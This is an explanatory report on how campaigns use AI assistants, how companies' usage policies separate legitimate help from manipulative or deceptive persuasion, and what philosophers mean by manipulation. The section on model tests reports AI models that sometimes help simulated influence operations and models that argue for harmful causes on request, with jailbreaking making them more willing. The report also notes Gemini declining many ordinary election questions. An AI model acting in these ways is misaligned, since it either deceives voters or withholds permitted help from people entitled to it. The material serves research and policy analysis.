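# Where legitimate campaign help ends and harmful automated persuasion begins

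## What do campaigns ask AI assistants to do?

Much of the daily work of campaigning for a candidate, a party or one side of a referendum is writing, including speeches, leaflets, fundraising emails and scripts for volunteers who knock on doors. Over the past few years, campaigns have given a growing share of this work to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A great deal of campaign work falls between uses few people would object to, such as tidying the grammar of a speech, and uses few would defend, such as telling voters the wrong polling day. The companies that build the assistants try to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones through usage policies, which set out what customers may do.

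The American midterm elections of November 2026 left a detailed record of what campaigns want from AI assistants.

### How widely campaigns use AI

The American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 57% of them used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%), and had risen by about twenty points in both groups. ChatGPT remained the most common tool (74%), while use of Claude had risen from 10% to 42%.

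Campaigns use AI mostly for internal work. Anchor Change, the consultancy of former Meta executive Katie Harbath, and several newsletter writers surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. Research (65%), news monitoring (64%) and drafting (59%) were among the most common uses, while 22% used AI to target voters and 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that, in the same survey, 53% used it to generate material for advertisements. With 68 respondents, one person's answer changes each figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

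The Washington Post searched federal campaign filings and found that 39 congressional candidates and around 30 parties and political action committees (bodies that raise and spend money on elections) reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, as quoted by Slashdot in *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The Republican National Committee had spent the most, roughly $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate real use. Even complete filings would be a poor guide to how much campaigns use AI, because a cheap subscription can produce one speech or several thousand emails.

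### The work, stage by stage

Before a campaign writes anything, it has to find out who lives in the district, what worries them, what the opponent has said and who might give money. An assistant can read and condense material that would take a researcher days, and 37% of the AAPC's consultants counted this among the most valuable help they got from AI, up from 24% in 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* describes more specialised products, including DonorAtlas, which collects data on possible donors, and RivalMind AI, which assembles dossiers on candidates. Axios's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republican strategists used a platform called Aaru to build a pool of simulated voters resembling a real area's population, then asked them about a candidate or an issue. Users praised its speed and realism, but a simulated poll informs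 a campaign about voters only to the extent that someone has checked it against real ones.

The Democratic National Committee was more cautious. It barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini to code and analyse data. The rule applies to few people outside the committee's staff, and 82% of Democrats in Anchor Change's small sample used Claude.

Planning help may matter most where there is no professional staff. In UCI's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), political scientist Louis DeSipio suggested that people considering a run for school board or city council could use AI to learn about their district before deciding.

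Campaigns also use AI for drafting. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told Deseret News that many campaigns already generate speech drafts and social media statements with AI, and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson gave the Post a similar list of emails, advertising copy and scripts. The progressive group Tech for Campaigns claims that in 2024 AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third. The result is usually a static message, such as a leaflet, email or television advertisement, that does not respond to its audience.

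Video was the most visible and most lopsided part of this work in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. Campaigns had spent $137 million on them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*; the group had found less than $50,000 in 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of the money, and more than 70% of the videos carried no notice that AI had been used. By 12 November the total had reached $187 million, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. These sums cover what campaigns paid to show the ads to voters, and the ads counted as "partly with AI" range from those with a stock shot of a handshake to those with a fabricated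 opponent. The researchers find the videos by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for tell-tale images, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). These methods would miss an ad that paired a ChatGPT script with camera footage, and the group calls its figures an undercount.

Once a campaign has a message, it decides who should receive it. American campaigns work from a voter file, a database of registered voters with details such as address, age and whether each person voted in past elections. Microtargeting means using data about a voter, or a narrow group the voter belongs to, to choose which message that voter receives. For example, a campaign might send its page on school meals only to homes with young children. AI can sort a voter file and estimate who is worth contacting. Michael Tesler, another political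 scientist at UCI, expects that if AI improves microtargeting, it will mainly help campaigns get people out to vote.

Tailoring, which people often conflate with microtargeting, is the separate step of writing or adapting a message to fit a particular person or group. A candidate who rewrites her speech for an audience of nurses is tailoring, and she needs no database to do it. If a campaign has two finished leaflets and only decides which street gets which, it is microtargeting without tailoring. Campaigns could once produce only as many versions as they could pay people to write, but that limit has mostly gone. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of a client's advertisement automatically, and the progressive start-ups Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI sell tools that generate social media advertisements.

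Canvassing, the oldest way to deliver campaign messages, means contacting voters one by one, at the door, by phone or by text, to learn their views, persuade them or get them to vote. Texting has grown as people stopped answering the door and gave up their landlines. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company, told NPR that he expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026 (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Scaled messaging means producing or sending campaign messages in large numbers, usually with little human work on each one. Bulk email automated the sending long ago. AI adds the writing and, increasingly, the steps that connect writing to sending. Harbath describes a system that progressive technologists were building in 2026. After leaving a doorstep, a canvasser records a voice memo. An AI agent, a program that carries out several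 steps by itself, then turns the recording into written notes, labels them by topic, writes the voter a reply that sounds like the candidate and leaves it ready in the texting tool. Such systems were still unusual, as 38% of the AAPC's consultants had tried an agent of any sort and 13% used one actively.

Campaigns can also have an assistant talk with voters directly. In this approach, called conversational persuasion, the AI answers what the voter says. Older campaign texts instead sent a "big block of information followed by a link", as the founder of one start-up put it in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Campaigns in both parties use AI this way, sometimes despite the candidate's own objections to it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally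 pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters.

The last job is to find out what works. Campaigns compare versions of an advertisement and spend money on the one that raises more donations or support. Republicans have also used Aaru to predict responses before an advertisement runs. Convos, which sells texting agents, tells its clients which questions and frustrations voters bring up most often, and this information shapes the next round of drafting.

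### Two ways to state an effect

Researchers who measure persuasion report it in one of two units.

A percentage-point effect is the change in the share of people who hold a view or vote a certain way. Suppose a campaign posts a leaflet to a random half of 2,000 voters and later asks all of them whom they support. Of the 1,000 who got no leaflet, 400 (40%) back the candidate, compared with 420 (42%) of the 1,000 who got one. The effect is two percentage points, or 20 extra supporters for every 1,000 leaflets. A company selling leaflets could describe the same result as a 5% increase in support, since 420 is 5% more than 400. A gap this small could easily arise by chance in a sample of 2,000, so experiments on campaign messages often need many thousands of participants.

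In other studies, people rate a candidate or a policy on a scale. A standard-deviation effect is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If ratings from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 and a message lifts the average from 50 to 55, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 standard deviations. A rise of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also an effect of 0.2, so readers can compare the two studies. An effect of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of people changed their minds, and it cannot be converted directly into votes, because a message can raise the average by making a candidate's firm supporters like her even more, without winning her any new ones.

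### Four features on which a line could be drawn

Complaints about AI in campaigns tend to conflate several issues. Whether an assistant should help with a message could depend on at least four things: whether its content is true, whether its sender is concealed, whether it is targeted, and whether software produces or delivers it at scale. Any of these can occur without the others, as some invented cases show.

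| Message | True? | Sender concealed? | Targeted? | Automated at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign posts an accurate note about a bus route to the forty households on it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A candidate's brother writes one letter by hand, posing as a neutral neighbour with a made-up grievance against the rival | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A candidate lies about the budget at a public meeting | No | No | No | No |
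| Software texts every registered voter the correct polling hours, in the campaign's name | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The hand-written letter is deception even though no computer was used to produce it, while the mass text, the most automated item in the table, misleads nobody. Deception here means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, including one about who is speaking or how many people agree.

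Real cases are harder to classify. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a video in which an AI-generated copy of his opponent, Jon Ossoff, mocked farmers in words Ossoff never spoke. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out posts on X. PolitiFact (2026) confirmed that Talarico had written the posts; only the footage was fake. A rule against false quotations would cover only the first video, while a rule against fabricated recordings would cover both.

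Concealment also takes two forms, hiding who is behind a message and hiding that a machine wrote it. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes a hypothetical supporter who tells the assistant on her phone to write a personal message to one friend, or to a hundred, drawing on her past correspondence with each. She signs her own name and means what the message says, but her friends may still believe she wrote it herself. Harbath doubts that a general label would help much here, since telling people that "AI was used" is about as informative as telling them that "computers were involved".

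The AAPC asked its members to rate hypothetical uses of AI, and 80% considered it ethical to test and optimise digital advertisements for persuasiveness. When an advertisement used a realistic AI recording of a candidate reading a quotation that had only appeared in print, 48% considered it ethical if the advertisement disclosed the method and 14% if it did not. For invented voters presented as "typical supporters", the figures were 21% with disclosure and 5% without. So these consultants largely accepted automated optimisation, but they objected to concealment, and to fabricated people even when the advertisement disclosed them. Because they earn their living by testing and targeting messages, their acceptance of optimisation is weaker evidence than their objection to the fake supporters.

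### An invented candidate on an island

One made-up case will serve to compare the rules that companies, philosophers and lawmakers have proposed. The place and the people are fictional. An island constituency has 4,000 registered voters, of whom 3,000 usually vote. At the last election the winning margin, the number of votes separating the winner from the runner-up, was 120, or 4% of the votes cast. A candidate for the seat has a few volunteers, little money, a copy of the voter file and a subscription to an AI assistant. Over the course of the campaign she asks it for seven things:

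1. a speech setting out why she is running;
2. a script for volunteers to use when they canvass door to door;
3. five versions of a leaflet, for fishing crews, parents, pensioners, shopkeepers and people who have recently moved to the island;
4. 3,000 individual letters, one for each person likely to vote, which the assistant is to write from the details in the voter file;
5. a chatbot that texts voters and answers their replies;
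6. letters praising her, signed by supporters she has invented, which is a form of astroturfing (faking independent public support by hiding that it comes from one organised source);
7. a message meant to keep her rival's voters at home on polling day, or demobilisation, which covers any attempt to stop people from voting, for example by intimidation or false information about how to vote.

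## What do AI companies allow, and do their models comply?

AI companies write usage policies that limit campaign work, and can suspend customers who break them. They also train their models to refuse certain requests. A model can recognise a request to invent supporters because the evidence is in the conversation, but it usually has no way to determine whether the paragraph it is drafting will go to one friend or to 50,000 voters. The company has a better chance of noticing because it can monitor an account over weeks, but it cannot track a text once the customer has copied it elsewhere.

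### OpenAI restricts scale and targeting

OpenAI bans political campaigning but uses the term more narrowly than people usually do. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, including messages that only imply support. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to help write or edit speeches, scripts and talking points, provided a person will deliver them. They may also use it for slogans, research, internal memos, budgets and data analysis.

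Users may not have the assistant:

- create campaign messages at scale, or automate sending them;
- decide which voter, donor or audience should receive which message;
- write individual or segmented messages for distribution, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent";
- run a public chatbot or agent that deals with voters, donors or the media;
- feed campaign content into another company's distribution tools;
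- produce fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters or comments.

Only the last of these necessarily involves deception. The others cover even accurate messages that a candidate signs with her own name. The restrictions apply to every user, so a retired teacher who wants to write to half the town for a candidate faces the same limits as the candidate's staff. On the invented island, the candidate could get her speech and her canvassing script from ChatGPT, but not the five versions of her leaflet, the 3,000 letters or the chatbot.

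The clause on human review is stricter than it may look, because companies often treat a human check as the safeguard that makes a risky use of AI acceptable. A reviewer can catch a mistake in a letter, but if the concern is scale and targeting, review does little, since the campaign can still send just as many letters and choose a different argument for each household.

Some everyday work is hard to place under these rules. OpenAI lists campaign emails and texts among its examples of prohibited uses and gives no minimum number. Yet OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated two weeks before the midterms, also permits "everyday writing" and translation. A note to twelve volunteers is presumably everyday writing and a fundraising appeal to 40,000 supporters presumably is not, but OpenAI does not define the boundary between them. Consultants have spoken openly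 about drafting fundraising emails and advertising copy with AI. Any who used ChatGPT for this and sent the results to a mailing list appear to have broken OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". In its election post, OpenAI adds that campaigns, policymakers and companies are still developing norms for AI in politics. It does not argue that a truthful mass email wrongs the people who receive it. Its reason would no longer apply once people had adapted, but OpenAI names no date or test for deciding when that has happened.

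### The Model Spec rule on political manipulation

OpenAI also gives its models a rule headed "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI assigns the rule "root" authority, its highest level, so neither a business building on the model nor a person chatting with it can switch the rule off.

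Under the rule, models must not supply advice or content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. They may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the candidate or cause, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI illustrates the boundary with four worked examples:

- **A speech for Candidate X.** A user wants a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice at the coming election. The model should write it, because the speech addresses no one in particular.
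- **A letter to neighbour John.** A user wants a letter that plays on John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer to draft a persuasive letter that is not aimed at him personally.
- **Posts for young Britons.** A user wants social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by dwelling on their economic worries. The model should decline and can offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a general audience.
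- **A father who wants an argument.** A 41-year-old man with two young daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests, along with the general case for the other candidate, but no persuasion tailored to him.

The father's case is the most revealing because he is asking about himself and nobody is misleading him. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation because it would be unhelpful. It also counts a tailored argument as a violation, because anyone could otherwise get one by posing as the person they hoped to influence. The model cannot check who is typing, so blocking John's neighbour means giving an honest voter a more general answer than he wanted. Even so, the approved reply mentions the father's daughters and his interest in AI policy. OpenAI allows information chosen for a person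 but not arguments built to persuade that person. The two can be hard to tell apart, since choosing which facts a father sees is one way of persuading him.

What OpenAI means by "manipulate" is less clear. John's letter and the posts for young Britons both exploit a weakness or a fear. But OpenAI also says models must refuse to write a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and that request mentions no fear, falsehood or weakness. If the letter is manipulative simply because it addresses a narrow group, the rule covers most of what campaigns call tailoring. Philosophers generally use "manipulate" more narrowly.

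The Model Spec and the campaign rules can also conflict. Suppose a candidate wants a speech about heating costs and hospital transport for a pensioners' club. The campaign rules allow it because she will deliver it herself. But a model that read the Model Spec strictly might refuse, because the speech is meant to win votes from a demographic group. Conversely, a model might not classify the leaflet for shopkeepers as manipulative, though the campaign rules prohibit it as a segmented message.

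OpenAI's reason for the rule differs slightly from its reason for restricting scaled messaging. It says it is taking a "cautious approach" to messages aimed at specific audiences as its models become more persuasive, while looking for ways to permit more political content. The strength of the restriction therefore depends partly on evidence about how persuasive the models are and whether tailoring makes their messages more persuasive.

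The text with these examples dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The first, on 18 December 2025, added principles for users under 18. The second, on 18 August 2026, dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's abilities. Neither entry mentions the political rule, but both refer to small unspecified edits. OpenAI may therefore have adjusted the rule's wording, though the notes give no sign that it changed the substance.

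### Anthropic moved from banning advocacy to banning deception

Anthropic's policy was at first stricter than OpenAI's and is now looser. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, barred customers from using Claude to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position". It also barred them from soliciting votes, donations or public support, and from lobbying officials about legislation. These bans applied regardless of honesty or scale. The island candidate could not have asked Claude for her speech, and on a literal reading a resident could not have asked it for a letter urging the council to build a bus shelter.

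The company enforced this policy. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings and, for some repeat offenders, bans. Most of the violations it saw in Claude conversations around the American election involved political campaigning. The policy prohibited all campaigning at the time, so we can't tell how many of these users were trying to deceive anyone, and some may only have wanted help with a leaflet. They were a small share of the people who discussed the election with Claude. In the week of the vote, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics in about two-thirds of election-related conversations.

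Anthropic replaced the blanket ban on 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had adopted the ban because nobody knew what risks AI-generated content posed to democracy. Users had since complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy permitted ordinary advocacy but prohibited deceptive campaigns, disruption of elections, and "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

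Anthropic described the conduct it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive", which are separate objections. A message is misleading if it leaves a voter with a false belief, and invasive if it relies on things about her that she never meant the campaign to know. For example, a letter that correctly tells a woman how a candidate's plan would affect her disabled son could be invasive without being misleading.

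The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, no longer lists the clause on personalised targeting. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded 12 November 2026 as the date printed on it. That was nine days after the midterms, so the change came too late to affect those campaigns. In elections, Anthropic now prohibits:

- automated calls or messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin;
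- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet;
- false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting procedures;
- disruption of voting, counting or certification;
- attempts to reduce turnout "through deception or intimidation".

A separate part of Anthropic's policy bars fake personas, astroturfing and hiding who paid for a message. Anthropic also requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. A campaign can therefore run a chatbot on Claude if the chatbot identifies itself as an AI, while OpenAI prohibits campaign chatbots regardless of what they disclose.

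Even with the clause removed, Anthropic forbids customers to break privacy law, to infer political opinions from biometric data, or to track people through their online activity and associations without consent. It also bars products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions. A campaign that scraped voters' social media accounts to find their anxieties might well break one of these rules. A campaign that used its voter file to send the school-meals leaflet to homes with young children probably would not, provided the law allows that use of the file.

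Two of the current rules leave room for argument. Suppose the island candidate has Claude write all 3,000 letters, then signs them without mentioning AI. She may have concealed the letters' "artificial origin", though not who sent them. The policy does not specify whether silence counts as concealment, or whether a letter she reads and signs is still an automated message. The rule on turnout covers only demobilisation that involves deception or intimidation, so it would not cover her sending her rival's supporters an accurate account of his broken promises in the hope that they stay at home. OpenAI prohibits demobilisation by any means.

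### How the rules compare

Google's and Meta's rules also focus mainly on deception. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, undisclosed impersonation, and passing off AI output as entirely human work, in each case when the aim is to deceive. It has no general ban on campaigning. Google's products have sometimes been more restrictive than its policy. During the 2024 elections, for example, the company had Gemini decline many questions about candidates and voting.

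Meta's policy for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, prohibits disinformation, unauthorised impersonation, fake online engagement and presenting the model's output as human-made. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone who accepts the licence can download it and run it on their own computers. Meta can set conditions in the licence, but it cannot see the conversations or close an account when a campaign runs the model privately.

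The table compares these policies on the four features that could separate legitimate help from harmful persuasion. The last two columns assume that the message is true and openly signed.

| Policy | False content | Concealed sender or AI origin | Targeting of truthful messages | Truthful messages at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Bans fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media | Bans | Bans | Bans |
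| Anthropic, June 2024 | Bans | Bans | Bans all advocacy | Bans all advocacy |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Bans | Bans | Bans if based on individual profiles or data | Allows some, with limits on mass vote solicitation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans | Bans | No specific ban; privacy rules apply | Allows if AI origin is not concealed |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans if meant to deceive | Bans if meant to deceive | No specific ban | No specific ban, except on spam |
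| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Bans | Bans | No specific ban; privacy rules apply | No specific ban, except on spam |

All the companies prohibit at least some forms of deception, but they differ on honest messages, where OpenAI is the outlier. A campaign breaks OpenAI's rules if it sends every registered voter an AI-written text with the correct polling hours and an accurate reason to vote for its candidate. Anthropic's current policy allows the same text if it does not hide that software wrote it.

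The ranking partly reverses on falsehood. Anthropic prohibits misleading information about candidates and policies in any format, including a speech. OpenAI's campaign rules mention fabricated endorsements and deceptive media but not ordinary false claims, such as one about a rival's budget. Other OpenAI rules may prohibit such claims, but the campaign guidance covers how many messages a candidate may send in much more detail than whether they must be accurate.

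### What tests of the models have found

Models do not always follow the rules their companies publish. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the company's models already do. It says models fall short because training lags behind revisions, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and never covers every situation. OpenAI also notes that a model rarely has information about a user's full circumstances or what will happen to its output. This makes the rule on scaled messaging very hard to follow, because a request for one email looks the same whether the user has ten recipients or a million.

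Anthropic has published the most detailed results on elections. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports how its models responded to 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were ones Anthropic considered legitimate, including requests for campaign content. Models were scored on whether they refused the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

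The scores were lower in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to change opinion using fake identities, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. The simulated user worked towards the goal over several turns, as a real operator might, rather than asking for it outright. In these tests, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

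Those figures are less reassuring if an operator can keep trying, as a determined one would. If every attempt were independent, a model that fails 6% of the time would have about a 46% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.94¹⁰). At a failure rate of 10%, the chance is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of abuse, and may close an account before the tenth attempt. The percentages also don't measure how useful the responses would have been to an operator when the model failed.

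In the same update, Anthropic describes its first test of whether models could plan and carry out a multi-step influence operation without a human prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure ability alone. Only two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, and the company judged that even these would need substantial human direction. The refusals therefore matter more for these models than for earlier ones, which would have completed fewer of the tasks had they agreed.

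Anthropic wrote the prompts, defined what counted as an appropriate answer and ran the tests on its own models. A perfect score therefore means that Claude complied with Anthropic's own policy. A critic who thinks campaign content should be prohibited would count some of the requests Anthropic labelled legitimate as harmful. The company did not give a separate score for personalised targeting, which its policy still prohibited in April 2026.

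OpenAI has tested its models against the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These totals are weak evidence about how the models handle elections. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per point, so a score for the political rule alone would rest on a handful of answers, and Guo and Wolfe do not discuss one. They also used simple, everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model.

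*SpecEval*, a study by outside researchers (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models from six developers against published rules of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 46 rules from an earlier version of the company's Model Spec, and AI judges decided whether the models' responses complied. GPT-4.1's own responses complied 79% of the time on average, but did worse on certain rules, including the one against political manipulation, which is one of the few that OpenAI lets nobody override.

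The result is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad responses. They used 20 prompts per rule, so each response moves a model's score by five percentage points. The judges could also be too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule on emergencies called for disclaimers and generic advice. A judge that reads "manipulate" broadly would likewise fail a model for writing a harmless appeal to a demographic group. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

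In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful if a user tells it to. One model played the persuader, another played the person it was talking to, and a third judged whether the persuader was really trying. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and support for terrorist groups. Many models, both open-weight and closed, frequently tried to persuade on harmful topics, and jailbreaking (wording a request to get round a model's safety training) could make them more willing. The experiment measured only attempts, so it cannot show that a real person would have changed their mind, and most of the topics were very different from those in a campaign leaflet. Still, it suggests that a model may argue for almost anything on instruction unless its developer has trained it not to.

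No two of these tests used the same prompts, rules and judges, so it is unsafe to rank the companies by their scores. A company could also score well by writing a permissive rule that is easy to follow. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should explain how they get models to follow their published specifications and report how far they succeed. For campaign work, that would mean separate figures for targeting, concealment and scaled messaging, since a single election score can hide a weakness in any of them.

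### How companies enforce the rules

Companies also act against accounts, because a model cannot track what happens to its output. The Washington Post reported the best-known case involving an ordinary campaign in January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary. The start-up Delphi had used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot called Dean.Bot for We Deserve Better, a political action committee. The committee supported Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman who was challenging President Biden for the nomination. Dean.Bot imitated Phillips, answered voters' questions and disclosed that it was an AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down.

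OpenAI said it suspended the developer for breaking its ban on political campaigning and for impersonating someone without his consent. It did so even though the bot was disclosed, which is consistent with the company's current view that campaign chatbots are unacceptable even with disclosure. But the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a chatbot that spoke in its own voice, or one that Phillips had approved. The committee told the Post that it had already asked Delphi to switch to open-source models. A suspension by OpenAI would not have affected a bot running on one of those.

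Covert operations make up most of the political cases in the companies' threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's first such report, dated March 2025, describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for clients in several countries. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found no viral posts. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI linked a marketing firm in the Philippines to accounts that had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments on the country's politics. The report also covers an operation, probably Russian, that produced German-language posts about Germany's 2025 election.

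In these cases the operators hid who was speaking, which every policy in the table prohibits. Much of the content was ordinary opinion that a real supporter might have posted, so a rule against only false statements would not have covered it. The reports are weaker evidence of how common such operations are, because companies can describe only what they detect and they choose which cases to publish. Companies can see what an operator asked a model to write, but they often have to rely on evidence from other platforms to work out who read it, and they can seldom learn whether it changed a vote.

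OpenAI also tries to limit the harm from images after users make them. It attaches metadata and, since 2026, an invisible watermark, so that people can check whether its tools produced a picture. When a request depicts election interference or might discourage voting, OpenAI has its image tool return a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic picture, so that viewers are less likely to mistake an invented scene for a photograph. The company acknowledges that such measures are not a complete solution. They also don't apply to text, which is what the island candidate's invented supporters would send.

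## When does persuasion become manipulation?

OpenAI tells its models not to help manipulate people's political views, and Anthropic bars products that use manipulative techniques to impair decisions. Applying either rule requires knowing how manipulation differs from a good campaign speech. Philosophers mostly agree about the extremes but disagree about what lies between them. Rational persuasion, which means giving a person reasons she can weigh for herself, is not manipulation. Coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative, is not manipulation either.

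In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: trickery, pressure, and influence that bypasses reason. He treats hidden influence as a way of bypassing reason, but it has shaped the debate about online campaigning enough to deserve separate treatment. Noggle has also taken a side in the dispute by defending a trickery account.

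People also use the word "manipulation" for tactics such as gerrymandering, where a party redraws constituency boundaries to its advantage. Gerrymandering changes the result without changing anyone's mind, so it needs a different analysis from campaign messages.

### Four messages from the island

Suppose the candidate on the invented island sends four messages. Every statement in them is true, and she signs them all.

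1. A leaflet for the houses along the harbour warns that the sea wall is too low to hold back a bad winter storm. Engineers have confirmed the risk, and the leaflet carries a photograph of a flooded kitchen.
2. An attack leaflet reports that her rival voted against a subsidy for the ferry. It leaves out that he voted for a larger one a month later.
3. A letter to fishing crews says that fishing families have always stood together and should do so again on polling day.
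4. A text message gives accurate burglary figures for her rival's years on the council. She schedules it for the evening when the ferry company will send out redundancy notices, hoping that worried people will be easier to win over.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason would exclude most of what people call manipulation. A person who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. The idea does fit subliminal advertising as people imagine it, such as a campaign winning votes by flashing a candidate's name on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, but few real tactics work like that.

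A looser reading covers any non-rational influence on a decision. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This reading works well for loaded names such as "death tax", the term the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advocated for the estate tax, which changes how people feel about the tax without telling them anything about it. But it also covers a graphic warning about texting while driving and a candidate who wears a suit to a debate. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation must make a person's reasoning worse. They then have to explain which reasons she should respond to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several rival answers, including her own view of her reasons, her real interests and morality.

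Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared manipulation to adjusting a person's psychological levers, which he identified as belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones. Her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. Someone manipulates her when he tries to move a lever away from the setting he thinks is ideal for her, even if he is mistaken about what is ideal, just as a liar asserts what he himself does not believe.

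The 1996 account handles a case from Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), in which legislators investigate a rival for corruption on charges they know to be baseless. Their announcement of the investigation is true, but they are still manipulating voters because they want to arouse a suspicion that they themselves think is unfounded. The account has more difficulty with a sincere racist, who is not manipulating anyone when he stirs up racial fear that he thinks is justified. Noggle accepts this and adds that the racist may be doing something worse than manipulation. That answer is coherent, but it means that a rule against manipulation would not cover some of the ugliest campaign material.

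Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for both accounts because they need no trick and the target knows what is going on. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but the doctor has made that awkward, so the patient takes the drug without being convinced. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted such pressure as manipulation if it fell short of coercion. The campaign equivalent is a canvasser who will not leave the doorstep until the householder promises her vote.

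Most writers in this group claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. They are right to limit the claim, because a misleading leaflet can manipulate people without putting pressure on them. Pressure also isn't always manipulative. If a tenants' group tells a councillor that it will campaign against her unless she supports rent control, few people would call that manipulation. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure becomes manipulative when the person applying it plays on a weakness that they believe will leave the target unable to resist.

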